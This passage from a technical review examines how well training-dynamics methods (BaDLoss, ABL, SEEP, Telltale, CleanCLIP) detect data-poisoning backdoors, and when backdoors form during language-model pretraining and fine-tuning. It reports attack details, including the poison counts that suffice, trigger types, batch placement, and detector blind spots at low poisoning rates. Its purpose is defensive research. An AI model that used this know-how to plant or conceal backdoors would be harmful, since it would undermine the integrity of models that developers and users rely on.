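Alex and colleagues chose the 40% cut-off by comparing ASRs on CIFAR-10, which a defender who doesn't know the triggers couldn't do. GTSRB is therefore the fairer test, because they applied the settings there unchanged. The choice matters a great deal:

| Share deleted | CIFAR-10: mean ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | GTSRB: mean ASR | GTSRB: clean accuracy |
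|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.24% | 91.33% | 48.16% | 96.84% |
| 20% | 60.24% | 90.95% | 35.94% | 97.59% |
| 30% | 33.25% | 89.88% | 24.47% | 96.06% |
| 40% | 11.35% | 88.43% | 10.53% | 94.75% |
| 50% | 6.39% | 85.75% | 4.96% | 91.45% |

Deleting the 10% of CIFAR-10 images that BaDLoss ranked as having the most unusual trajectories left the mean ASR as high as with no defence. Poison made up 8% of the data, so a perfect ranking would have removed all of it. Many poisoned images must have had less unusual trajectories than thousands of clean ones, so BaDLoss can protect the network only by deleting a large amount of clean data.

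BaDLoss deletes a larger share of clean images from small classes than from large ones. In the GTSRB test with six attacks, it deleted 95.1% of the poisoned images, along with 25.5% of the clean images in the largest classes (about 1,300 images each) and 52.5% of those in the smallest (about 140 each). Alex and colleagues think losses on rare signs are more erratic because the network sees few examples of them. Much of this damage doesn't show in overall accuracy, because rare signs contribute little to it. Drawing the trusted images from every class might help, but Alex and colleagues did not test this.

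Small datasets cause a similar problem. On Imagenette, which has about 9,500 training photographs in ten classes, BaDLoss reduced the mean attack success rate of five simultaneous attacks from 72.81% to 19.17%. The patch attack still worked on 35.56% of triggered images and the sinusoid attack on 53.18%.

### Why ABL failed in the same comparison

Alex and colleagues also tested ABL, and it gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10. With one attack at a time, the mean ASR was 81.34% with ABL and 79.20% with no defence at all. With seven attacks at once, ABL reduced it from 81.12% to 63.87%. Li and colleagues had reported a mean of 7.69% with ABL. However, the two tests differ in almost every respect:

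| | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 | Mostly 10% | 0.05% to 3% per attack |
| Network | Small WideResNet | ResNet-50 |
| Augmentation | None | Random crops and flips |
| Images flagged | 1% | 15% |
| What happens to them | The network unlearns them | Deletion, then retraining |

As the last row shows, the retest didn't use the second half of ABL, the unlearning step. Alex and colleagues found that step unstable, so they deleted the 15% of images with the lowest losses and retrained. This makes the detector's task harder, because unlearning needs only a small, pure sample of the poison, whereas deletion works only if the detector finds nearly all of it.

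Even so, the missing unlearning step probably isn't the whole explanation. The retest deleted 7,500 images, enough to include all of the about 500 that the patch attack poisoned, yet the ASR stayed at 92.36%. This suggests that many patched images didn't have especially low losses.

The poisoning rate is the most likely reason. Li and colleagues assumed that ABL would isolate a much smaller share of images than the share poisoned, for example 1% against 10%. That assumption fails when only 1% of images are poisoned. At such low rates, the network also learns some attacks more slowly than clean data, so the poisoned images still have high losses when ABL selects images with low losses. ABL's recall depended on the poisoning rate in the same way in Guo and colleagues' tests.

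A test on text that included ABL's unlearning step supports the same conclusion. In *SEEP*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) used ABL against an attack that replaces words with synonyms, on a classifier that decides whether a sentence answers a question. At poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, ABL cut the ASR from above 98% to 0.2% or less. At 1%, the ASR was 93.9% because ABL had picked the wrong examples to unlearn. On film reviews, though, ABL failed at all four rates, so a high poisoning rate isn't enough for ABL to work.

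Augmentation, which can crop out a small patch, may have contributed to the failure on CIFAR-10. The retest used no augmentation on GTSRB, where ABL reduced the ASR of the single patch attack from 90.37% to 1.97%. The poisoning rate was also higher, at 2%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

In this comparison, BaDLoss had the advantages of recording its CIFAR-10 trajectories without augmentation and deleting 40% of the data, where ABL deleted 15%. On CIFAR-10, the two methods performed about equally for the same amount of deleted data. Across seven attacks, ABL left a mean ASR of 63.87% after deleting 15%, which is between BaDLoss's 82.24% after deleting 10% and 60.24% after deleting 20%. The whole trajectory was clearly more informative on GTSRB, where BaDLoss left a mean ASR of 48.16% after deleting 10% and ABL left 86.20% after deleting 15%.

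### Finding a few poisoned texts, then their neighbours

SEEP (short for "seed and propagation"), which He and colleagues propose for text classifiers, uses training dynamics only to find a small number of poisoned examples. It then finds the others by their similarity to these seeds. Unlike BaDLoss, it needs no trusted clean set.

He et al. fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, for three epochs on each poisoned dataset. After each epoch they recorded $p$, the probability the model gave to each training text's label. An earlier technique maps each example by the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities, which separates easy examples, hard examples and examples on which the model keeps changing its answer. Most poisoned texts have high means, but so do many easy clean texts, because a fine-tuned model soon becomes confident about most of its training data.

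SEEP spreads out this crowded region by replacing each probability with

$$b = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

and averaging $b$ over the epochs. Suppose a clean review has probabilities of 0.96, 0.99 and 0.99, and a poisoned one has 0.90, 0.999 and 0.999. The clean review has the higher mean probability, 0.980 against 0.966. But its values of $b$ are 25, 100 and 100, with a mean of 75, while those of the poisoned review are 10, 1,000 and 1,000, with a mean of 670. The inverse makes the difference between "very confident" and "almost certain" count for much more than a slow start. When $p$ is close to 1, the loss $-\ln p$ is almost equal to $1-p$, so $b$ is roughly one divided by the loss. SEEP is therefore still looking for extremely low losses, but at any epoch instead of a fixed one.

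The 1% of texts with the highest mean $b$ become the seeds. SEEP then compares the model's representations of the texts, taken from its last hidden layer at the end of training. It adds the five nearest neighbours of every seed to the suspected set, then the neighbours of those, and so on. After each round it measures how well the new texts fit the region that the seeds occupy, and it stops when the fit falls below a set level. The search needs seeds because the representations alone don't always make clear which texts are poisoned. He and colleagues show a case where this happens, with two separate groups of outliers.

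If the seeds include clean texts, SEEP also adds their clean neighbours, which can ruin the search. When He and colleagues chose the seeds by plain mean probability, SEEP flagged 46.26% of the clean film reviews and 87.93% of the clean question-and-sentence pairs under the synonym attack. When they used the inverse, it flagged 5.73% and 0.50%.

The experiments covered four attacks, mainly at a 20% poisoning rate. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and synonyms. The table shows the mean attack success rate (ASR) over the four attacks and the ASR of a model trained on clean data, which sometimes gives the attacker's answer to a triggered text by mistake.

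| Dataset | No defence | SEEP | Model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 98.4% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 98.5% | 50.4% | 43.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 99.7% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| QNLI (questions and sentences) | 99.6% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

Most of the 50.4% on OLID is ordinary error rather than a failure of the defense. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that of the undefended models.

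The neighbour search accounts for much of this success against the hardest attack. He and colleagues compared SEEP with a version that deletes the same number of texts by $b$ alone. For the fixed sentence on film reviews, the ASRs were close, at 2.3% with SEEP and 4.1% with deletion by $b$ alone. For the synonym attack, SEEP left an ASR of 29.4%, while deletion by $b$ alone left 95.6%. He and colleagues suggest that the model needs longer to link a pattern of synonyms to the label, so most texts poisoned this way do not reach extreme confidence within three epochs.

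### A signal other than loss

The loss depends only on the probability of the label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, instead measured how much information the network keeps about each image. They used mutual information:

$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\ln\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

$X$ is the input image and $T$ is the network's last hidden layer. Their mutual information would be 0 if $T$ were the same for every image, and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if $T$ showed only which of two equally common groups an image belongs to. In an ordinary network, $T$ differs at least slightly from one image to the next, so the true mutual information stays at its maximum throughout training. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise inside the network to blur tiny differences, and estimated the mutual information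 separately for each class at several stages of training.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the curves depended on the attack. For clean images and images with BadNets patches, $I(X;T)$ first rose quickly and then fell as the network discarded unneeded detail. It stayed higher for the patched images, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the network keeping information about both the patch and the original content. For Blend, whose trigger covers the whole image, $I(X;T)$ fell almost to zero, as if the network had kept only whether the trigger was present. The curve for images warped by WaNet resembled the clean curve early in training and diverged later.

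Liu and colleagues combined such differences with a similar measure for the network's predictions into a score that is low when the target class develops like the clean classes. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch had the lowest score of six attacks, 0.28. FTrojan, which hides an invisible trigger in the image's frequencies, had the highest, 0.55. A trigger that people can see may therefore have the least effect on how the target class develops inside the network. The patch was also among the attacks whose loss fell fastest in Li and colleagues' experiments, so the two signals may miss different attacks.

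A defender can't yet use this score to find poison, because it requires separate curves for the clean and poisoned images of the target class, which can't be calculated without knowing which images are poisoned. A defender could plot one curve for the whole class, but this works less well when there is little poison. At a 10% poisoning rate, about half of the images labelled "airplane" would be poisoned, and at 1% fewer than a tenth would be. In the 1% experiments, $I(X;T)$ for the whole target class ended up nearly indistinguishable from that of the clean classes.

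### Poison that develops like clean data

Comparing loss trajectories can't find poison whose trajectory resembles that of clean data. In the three-epoch example, a patched dog image labelled "airplane" with losses of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.6 would score −3.80. The ordinary clean image scores higher, at −3.51, so BaDLoss would keep the patched image even if it deleted almost all the others.

This can happen by accident. If the network learns a trigger slowly at a low poisoning rate and quickly at a high one, there should be a rate in between at which it learns the trigger about as fast as the clean data. In the toy model, that rate is 2%, where the weights on the white square and on blue sky both reach 3 after 3,000 steps. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that BaDLoss may struggle at such a rate. However, similar averages don't always hide the poison, because individual trajectories can still be unusual.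 In their run with seven attacks, the average loss on the patched images followed the clean average fairly closely, yet BaDLoss still reduced that attack's ASR from 91.58% to 1.71%.

How well BaDLoss works also depends on the type of training. In contrastive learning, a network learns without labels by recognising which altered pictures come from the same original. Other researchers had found that clean and poisoned examples develop much more alike under this kind of training, and in the 2024 version of their paper, Alex and colleagues expected BaDLoss to perform far worse with it.

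SEEP can find poisoned texts with ordinary trajectories if their internal representations are close to those of the seeds. But if the model never becomes unusually confident about any of the poison, SEEP will use clean texts as seeds and search near those instead. An attacker who knows about these defences could also try to make poison resemble clean data, which Alex and colleagues consider possible but think would take a lot of resources.

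## How little poison can these methods detect?

In the CIFAR-10 test with seven simultaneous attacks, BaDLoss deleted 20,000 images, of which at most about 4,000 were poisoned. Its precision was therefore at most about 20%, compared with about 8% for deleting images at random.

How well a detector works with less poison depends on the number of poisoned examples, how far their scores are from those of clean examples, and the base rate, which is the poisoned share of the examples being scored. When the detector scores the whole training set, the base rate equals the poisoning rate.

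An attacker can benefit from a lower base rate without weakening the attack. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) put the same 1,500 patched images into training sets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million captioned images. This lowered the base rate from 0.3% to 0.05%, but the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed, at 99.73%, 98.85% and 99.94%.

### Why a gap between average curves is not enough

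Suppose a detector gives every example a suspicion score. The scores of clean examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of 250 poisoned examples have the same spread but a mean of 1. The standard error of the poisoned average is $1/\sqrt{250}$, or about 0.06, so the two averages are about 16 standard errors apart and would be clearly separated on a plot.

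The individual scores still overlap heavily. With a cut-off that only 0.1% of clean examples exceed, the defender catches just 1.8% of the poisoned ones, or four or five out of 250. The table shows what happens as the gap between the means widens.

| Gap between the means | AUROC | Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Recall at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
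| 2 | 0.92 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 82% | 23% |
| 6 | above 0.9999 | 99.8% | 89% |

An AUROC of 0.998 looks almost perfect, but at the strictest cut-off this detector misses three quarters of the poison.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar overlap in real loss trajectories. With a white-square trigger on CIFAR-10, the average loss on poisoned images was always lower than on clean ones. But in a map of individual trajectories at a 1% poisoning rate, the poisoned ones were scattered among the clean ones.

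Telltale is meant to widen the separation between clean and poisoned examples. It discards the epochs before training converges, because the relative difference between clean and poisoned losses is larger afterwards. A small network compresses the remaining losses, and a Fourier transform describes them by frequency, which captures how each loss fluctuates. A clustering algorithm then picks out the loss trajectories that fall outside the main group.

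Telltale detected poisoned images much more accurately when it discarded the early epochs. In a test with 500 patched images, it had a recall of 90.21% and a false-positive rate of 2.13% when it used the full trajectories, which works out to a precision of about 30%. With only the later epochs, and the same number of poisoned images and base rate, recall was 99.90% and the false-positive rate was 0.17%, for a precision of about 86%.

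A defender can also change the training to make poisoned and clean samples easier to tell apart. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signals left by ordinary training are often too weak at low poisoning rates. Its method, Confusion Training, adds images verified as clean, gives them random labels, and weights them heavily. This keeps the network from learning the normal link between content and label, but it can still learn the trigger, so it fits the poisoned images and not the clean ones.

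Confusion Training doesn't always help when there is very little poison. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested it on the clean-label attack Narcissus with 25 poisoned images. The method found three of them (12%) and wrongly flagged 8.31% of the clean images.

### What the base rate does to precision

If a detector has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and a share $\pi$ of the examples is poisoned, its precision is

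$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Telltale's results on CIFAR-10 show how strongly $\pi$ affects the outcome. The precision in the last column follows from the other figures.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 5% | 2,500 | 99.45% | 0.17% | 97% |
| Patch, 3% | 1,500 | 99.13% | 0.18% | 94% |
| Patch, 1% | 500 | 99.02% | 0.21% | 83% |
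| Patch, 0.5% | 250 | 98.30% | 0.22% | 69% |
| Narcissus, 0.05% | 25 | 96.00% | 0.61% | 7% |

Recall hardly changes, but precision falls from 97% to 7%. In the Narcissus test, Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned images but also flagged about 305 clean ones. Losing 305 clean images out of 50,000 would do little harm, so Telltale is still a very good filter here. But because most of the flagged images are clean, a flag would be a poor basis for accusing whoever supplied the image.

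The arithmetic is much harsher for language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in a training set of 260 billion tokens. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, that is 250 documents among 260 million. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 260,000 clean documents. Even if it found all the poison, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be

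$$f \approx \frac{250}{260{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000001$$

or about one in a million. A person who spent one minute on each of the 260,000 documents would need over 4,300 hours to check them, about two years of full-time work. Deleting them all unread would cost only 0.1% of the training text. A false-positive rate of 0.1% is therefore cheap for automatic deletion and very expensive for human review.

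It's unclear whether a loss-based detector could detect even 0.1% poison in such data. Telltale needs many epochs after training has converged, but language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. The defender could instead run all the text through 30 saved checkpoints. Computing a loss takes roughly a third as much compute as a training step, so this would take about ten times as much compute as the training.

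Telek (2024) found in *Evaluating Backdoor Defense Techniques for Large Language Models* that one epoch of fine-tuning on poisoned data was enough to plant a backdoor in a Llama chat model. A log of that run would contain only one loss for each example, recorded just before the model trained on it.

Telltale also did well on text, but with small classifiers. It found 99.42% of the poisoned film reviews at a 3% poisoning rate, and 95.44% of the poisoned questions in another dataset at 1%. A rate of 1% is about 10,000 times the rate in the pretraining example, so we can infer little from these results about finding 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining set.

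### A test on 1.5 million captioned images

CleanCLIP is mainly a method for repairing poisoned models, but Bansal and colleagues also tested whether training dynamics could find the poison at low rates. They used CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. For image $i$, the loss is

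$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is an adjustable constant. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of all those in the batch. A matching term does the same for each caption. This is called contrastive training.

Carlini and Terzis showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that 300 poisoned images in a dataset of 3 million were enough to backdoor a contrastive image-text model. Bansal and colleagues later reached an attack success rate of 95.26% with only 75. Each poisoned image had a trigger and a false caption such as "a photo of a banana".

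With 300 poisoned pairs, the average similarity between image and caption rose much faster during training for the poisoned pairs than for a random sample of 10,000 clean ones. To test detection, the researchers trained three models on 1.5 million pairs each, of which 75, 300 or 1,000 were poisoned with a faint noise pattern. At various epochs, they flagged the 10% of pairs with the highest similarity.

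Recall depended on both the epoch and the amount of poison. With 300 poisoned pairs, it dropped suddenly at epoch 50. Later epochs worked well with 75 poisoned pairs but not with 1,000, and no single epoch worked well for all three models. A defender who doesn't know the amount of poison therefore can't tell which epoch to use.

Precision would be tiny at any epoch, because 10% of the dataset is 150,000 pairs:

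| Poisoned pairs | Precision at 100% recall | Precision at 50% recall | Precision of random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.005% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.33% | 0.067% |

A stricter cut-off gave better precision. With 1,000 poisoned pairs, the researchers flagged only the 5,000 pairs with the highest similarity at epoch 8. These included 368 of the poisoned pairs, for a precision of 7.4% and a recall of 36.8%. Random flagging would have found about three. For WaNet, the attack that warps images, the flagged set included 168 poisoned pairs, for a precision of 3.4%. Flagging by similarity during training did far better than random flagging, but it missed most of the poisoned pairs.

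### Why contrastive training may hide the difference

These results seem to conflict with Alex and colleagues' expectation that BaDLoss would do much worse under contrastive training, where clean and poisoned examples develop more alike. This may be because the results and the expectation concern different kinds of contrastive training, one with captions and one without.

In ordinary classification, if an image of a dog has a white square added and is labelled "airplane", its loss falls at an unusual speed because the label contradicts everything in the image except the square. Training without labels or captions involves no such contradiction. The network only has to match two altered copies of the same image, and both the dog's fur and the square help it do so. The task is the same for clean images, so there is less reason for the loss to fall at a different speed on images with the square.

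The other images in the batch may also make the network learn the trigger more slowly. If 1% of images are patched, each patched image shares its batch of 128 with an average of 1.3 other patched images. Training pushes different images apart, including these, which discourages the network from relying on the square they share. The losses on patched images would then fall more slowly than they do in training with labels.

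CLIP's captions work more like labels. The poisoned pairs match photographs of unrelated things with captions about bananas, and the photographs share only the trigger. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, a batch of 128 also rarely contains two of them, so the loss seldom pushes a poisoned image away from another poisoned pair's caption. Both could plausibly explain why the similarity of poisoned pairs rose so quickly, but the CleanCLIP experiments did not test either explanation.

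If they are right, an attack that keeps captions correct should be harder to detect. Bansal and colleagues also tried a detector that doesn't use training dynamics. It used a separate, clean CLIP model to measure how similar each image was to its caption, then flagged the 10,000 least similar pairs. This detector found 64.66% of 1,500 patched images with false captions, but only three of 1,500 when the attacker patched images whose captions already mentioned bananas.

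### Poisoned 3D scenes

For some attacks, training dynamics may also be the wrong place to look. *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors at four stages of 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Training adjusts, adds and removes blobs until the rendered views match the photographs.

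The benchmark has 37 clean scenes and 414 poisoned variants from four attacks. StealthAttack inserts an object that appears from one viewpoint. Poison-Splat adds faint noise to the photographs so that training produces far too many blobs, which wastes memory and time. 3D-GSW and GuardSplat hide a message in the finished model. They were designed as watermarks, but the benchmark counts any unauthorised change to the model as poisoning.

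The best AUROC at each stage was:

| Attack | Photographs | Reconstructed geometry | Training dynamics | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthAttack | 0.768 | 0.766 | 0.780 | 0.681 |
| Poison-Splat | 0.496 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.806 |
| 3D-GSW | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 0.689 |
| GuardSplat | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 0.488 |

The training detector that reached 0.780 measures how strongly each photograph pushes the blobs and looks for unusually large values. Bui-Huynh and colleagues attribute its result to noise that StealthAttack adds during training, which makes training less stable. But its lead over the best photograph detector is only 0.012, too small a difference to mean much with 37 clean scenes.

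At a cut-off that catches 95% of the StealthAttack variants, the training detector also flags 78.4% of the clean scenes (29 of 37). The best photograph detector flags 62.2% (23 of 37). If one scene in a hundred were poisoned, only about 1.2% of the training detector's alarms would be correct.

Poison-Splat acts through training but is easiest to detect in the finished model. The attack produces an excess of blobs, but both training detectors used gradients and neither counted blobs. A detector that tracked the number of blobs during training might do better than 0.598. The two watermarks are added after training, so training dynamics can't reveal them.

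### Rare but legitimate data

Some clean examples behave unusually during training because they are rare, like the traffic signs that BaDLoss deleted at the highest rate. A low overall false-positive rate can hide the loss of these examples. Telltale's false-positive rate was only 0.18% on the same traffic-sign dataset, against a different attack. That is still dozens of images, and the rate doesn't show whether most of them were of rare signs.

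Gao, Peng and colleagues examined the clean CIFAR-10 images that Telltale wrongly flagged in two of their tests. The trained network misclassified about 59% of the 104 images in one test and about 59% of the 113 in the other. They describe such images as similar to noise. Deleting a useless or mislabelled image may improve the training set, but a network can also misclassify an unusual photograph of a real dog, and it needs such examples to handle unusual dogs.

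Ordinary text can also have a very low or very high loss. A licence notice that appears in thousands of documents soon reaches a very low loss, while a document in a rare language may keep a high loss for most of training. A detector that treats very easy and very hard examples as suspicious would tend to flag both.

Other signals may have the same weakness. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that, in a poisoned CLIP model, poisoned examples have far fewer close neighbours than clean ones. A rare but legitimate image could also have few neighbours. The paper also reports an unintentional backdoor in Conceptual Captions, the dataset of 3 million captioned images used in the CLIP experiments above. The images involved were captioned as a birthday cake with candles in the shape of numbers. No attacker put them there, so a defender looking for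 sabotage would consider this a false alarm, but it would be useful to one looking for any accidental trigger.

### Removing the poison or raising an alarm

To prevent a backdoor by deleting poisoned documents, a defender has to leave too few for the backdoor to work. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. If those figures hold in general, a detector with 90% recall would defeat an attack that used 250 documents, because only 25 would remain, but would fail against one that used 2,500, because 250 would remain. More poison is usually easier to notice, but removing enough of it requires higher recall.

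The CLIP detector found only 368 of 1,000 poisoned pairs. The remaining 632 were far more than the 75 that can be enough for a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues also tried to make the model unlearn the flagged pairs, as ABL does, but the attack success rate was still 98.53%. Giving the unlearning more weight didn't help.

Qi and colleagues point out that a detector with imperfect recall can still support other defences. ABL's unlearning step, for example, needs only a small sample of the poison, but the sample should be pure. Bansal and colleagues attribute the failure on CLIP to undetected poison, but low precision may also have contributed, since more than 92% of the flagged pairs were clean. Telek studied how unlearning in language models depends on the detector by testing many different recall and false-positive rates.

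If a method only has to establish that a dataset contains poison, counting the images it flags is a poor way to do so. Telltale flagged 620 images (1.24%) in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, but only about 584 when the dataset contained 500 patched images. Those 584 included nearly all the poison and 84 clean images.

In a pretraining set, the number of flagged documents would be even less informative. If each of 260 million clean documents had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, the number of false alarms would have a standard deviation of about 510. Flagging all 250 poisoned documents would raise the total by only about half that amount.

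Reading a sample of the flagged examples works much better. In the CLIP test where 368 of the 5,000 flagged pairs were poisoned, a random sample of 50 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one poisoned pair, and would include nearly four on average. For WaNet, the chance is about 82%. A reviewer who found several unrelated photographs with captions about bananas would have good reason to investigate, even though the detector can't clean the dataset. This wouldn't work if the attacker had kept the captions correct, because the reviewer would see only bananas captioned as bananas, with a trigger that might be too faint to notice.

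## When during training does a backdoor take hold?

The detectors described so far score training examples. A defender may also want to know when the network learned the backdoor, for example to go back to a checkpoint saved before that point. The answer depends on what counts as learning it. At least four moments are reasonable choices:

- First exposure: the training step whose batch contains the first poisoned example.
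- First change in the weights: the update that this batch causes.
- First measurable behaviour: the earliest checkpoint at which the trigger makes a detectable difference to the output.
- Reliable behaviour: the point from which the trigger works nearly every time.

Every batch changes the weights, so poisoned data starts to affect the model at the step where it first appears. That effect is very hard to see, because one poisoned document in a batch of 1,024 contributes only about a thousandth of the gradient. *PoTS* (2025) describes an audit that checks whether a single fine-tuning step fits the data the trainer claims to have used. For most language models in its tests, the signal appeared when about 10% of the data was poisoned, a hundred times the share in that example. For a small Llama model it appeared only at 50%, and it got weaker when the audit covered more than one step.

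### Seventy-two poisoned models

The most detailed evidence on when the behaviour appears comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. For their gibberish backdoor, they pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as much text.

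Souly and colleagues trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each setup, for a total of 72 models.

They chose gibberish partly because it is measurable during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests isn't, because a model without safety training continues harmful text anyway. To measure gibberish, they used perplexity:

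$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token of the output, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had picked each token from 20 equally likely ones. At regular intervals, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger phrase at the end. They measured how much the trigger raised the average perplexity, and considered the text noticeably degraded and the attack successful if the increase was above 50.

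This threshold is better for finding when the behaviour first becomes measurable than when it becomes reliable. An average increase of 50 could mean that all 300 continuations got somewhat worse, or that 30 turned into gibberish, with an increase of 500 each, while the other 270 stayed normal.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the increase was above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model, so a 22-fold difference in the poisoning rate had little effect on the outcome.

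### The shape of the curves

Anthropic published plots of these runs with approximate readings. In the table, the number of documents seen by the start of the rise is calculated from the share of training completed.

| Model | Poisoned documents in the dataset | Rise begins at | Documents seen by then | Perplexity increase late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 250 | 45% of training | 113 | 410 to 520 |
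| 7B and 13B | 250 | 55–60% | 138 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 600M | 250 | 75% | 188 | 240 |
| All four sizes | 500 | 20–25% | 100 to 125 | 355 to 460 |

The curves stay close to zero for a long time and then climb steeply. With 500 documents, most of the climb happens between 25% and 55% of the way through training, and then the curves fluctuate without a clear trend.

The number of poisoned documents seen predicts the start of the climb much better than the share of training completed. For the 600M model, the rise came after roughly 150 to 250 documents, whether the dataset was half the standard size, the standard size or twice that. The 7B and 13B models behaved almost identically to each other. Runs with 100 documents may have failed because they ended at about the point where a climb could have started, since hardly any model began to climb before it had seen 100.

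The ranges across seeds overlap for all four sizes throughout training with 500 documents, but are further apart with 250. The random placement of the documents explains little of this, because a run with 250 documents will have seen 125 by the halfway point, give or take about eight. The difference between 113 documents for the 2B model and 188 for the 600M model is much larger. With three seeds per setting, it's hard to say how much of this difference comes from model size rather than chance.

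In Anthropic's plots of raw perplexity for the 600M model, output after the trigger starts training with a perplexity of about 200 to 350, against 25 to 50 for ordinary output, and drops to between 50 and 100 over the first 50 to 100 poisoned documents. The plots of the increase in perplexity don't show this early gap. A backdoor is an unlikely cause, because perplexity never climbs afterwards in the runs with 100 poisoned documents. A barely trained model may just write badly after an unfamiliar string. Dating the backdoor by the first perplexity gap above 50 could therefore place it long before it formed.

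When the 13B model is trained with 250 poisoned documents, the first one arrives on average after 0.4% of training, or about 1 billion tokens. But the trigger only starts to have an effect at 55% to 60%, after at least 143 billion tokens, and its effect is strongest only after about 85%. If a defender went back to the 50% checkpoint, the trigger would do nothing, but the model would already have processed about 125 poisoned documents and might need only a few more for the backdoor to appear.

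### How the poison is spread over batches

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors on Pythia, a family of open language models. Its developers published many checkpoints along with the state of the optimizer, which lets researchers resume training as if it had never stopped. The team started from a checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-weight model about halfway through its 143,000 training steps and trained it for up to 300 more steps on partly poisoned data. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a phrase of three Latin-sounding words.

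They varied the density of poisoned examples within a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). At a given density, the attack success rate (ASR) depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on and hardly at all on how many clean batches came in between.

When the density of poison in each batch was higher, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total to work. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences, so 1,024 poisoned examples take ten steps at 10% density but only two at 50%. In the toy logistic model, by contrast, only the total count matters. The difference may be because optimizers such as Adam, which are common in language-model training, rescale each update by the recent size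 of the gradients, so five times as much poison in a batch doesn't move the weights five times as far.

Souly and colleagues haven't tested the hypothesis directly. They expect it to matter little for real attacks, because these would rarely put many poisoned documents in one batch. With batches as large as Pythia's, the 13B model would train on one of its 250 poisoned documents about every 500 steps.

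The stage of pretraining made little difference either. The team trained checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 on batches made up entirely of poison, using the same learning rate for each. All three had a high ASR after four batches. When each checkpoint kept its original learning rate, it needed about as many batches, but the results at step 35,000 were noisier.

### Poison first, last or at random

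The order of the training examples matters more in fine-tuning. To backdoor Llama into complying with harmful requests, Souly and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples with harmless instructions and an equal number of refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The model saw every example once, in batches of 32.

With the poison spread at random, the size of the dataset again mattered very little. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

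$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. As $\beta$ grows, $0.86^{\beta}$ shrinks towards zero and the ASR approaches 86%. According to the formula, an ASR of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

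They then put all the poison, together with the matching refusals, at the beginning or end of a run with 10,000 examples. Poison at the end worked about as well as random placement with at least 100 poisoned examples. Poison at the beginning mostly failed, because the model then trained on thousands of clean examples before the test.

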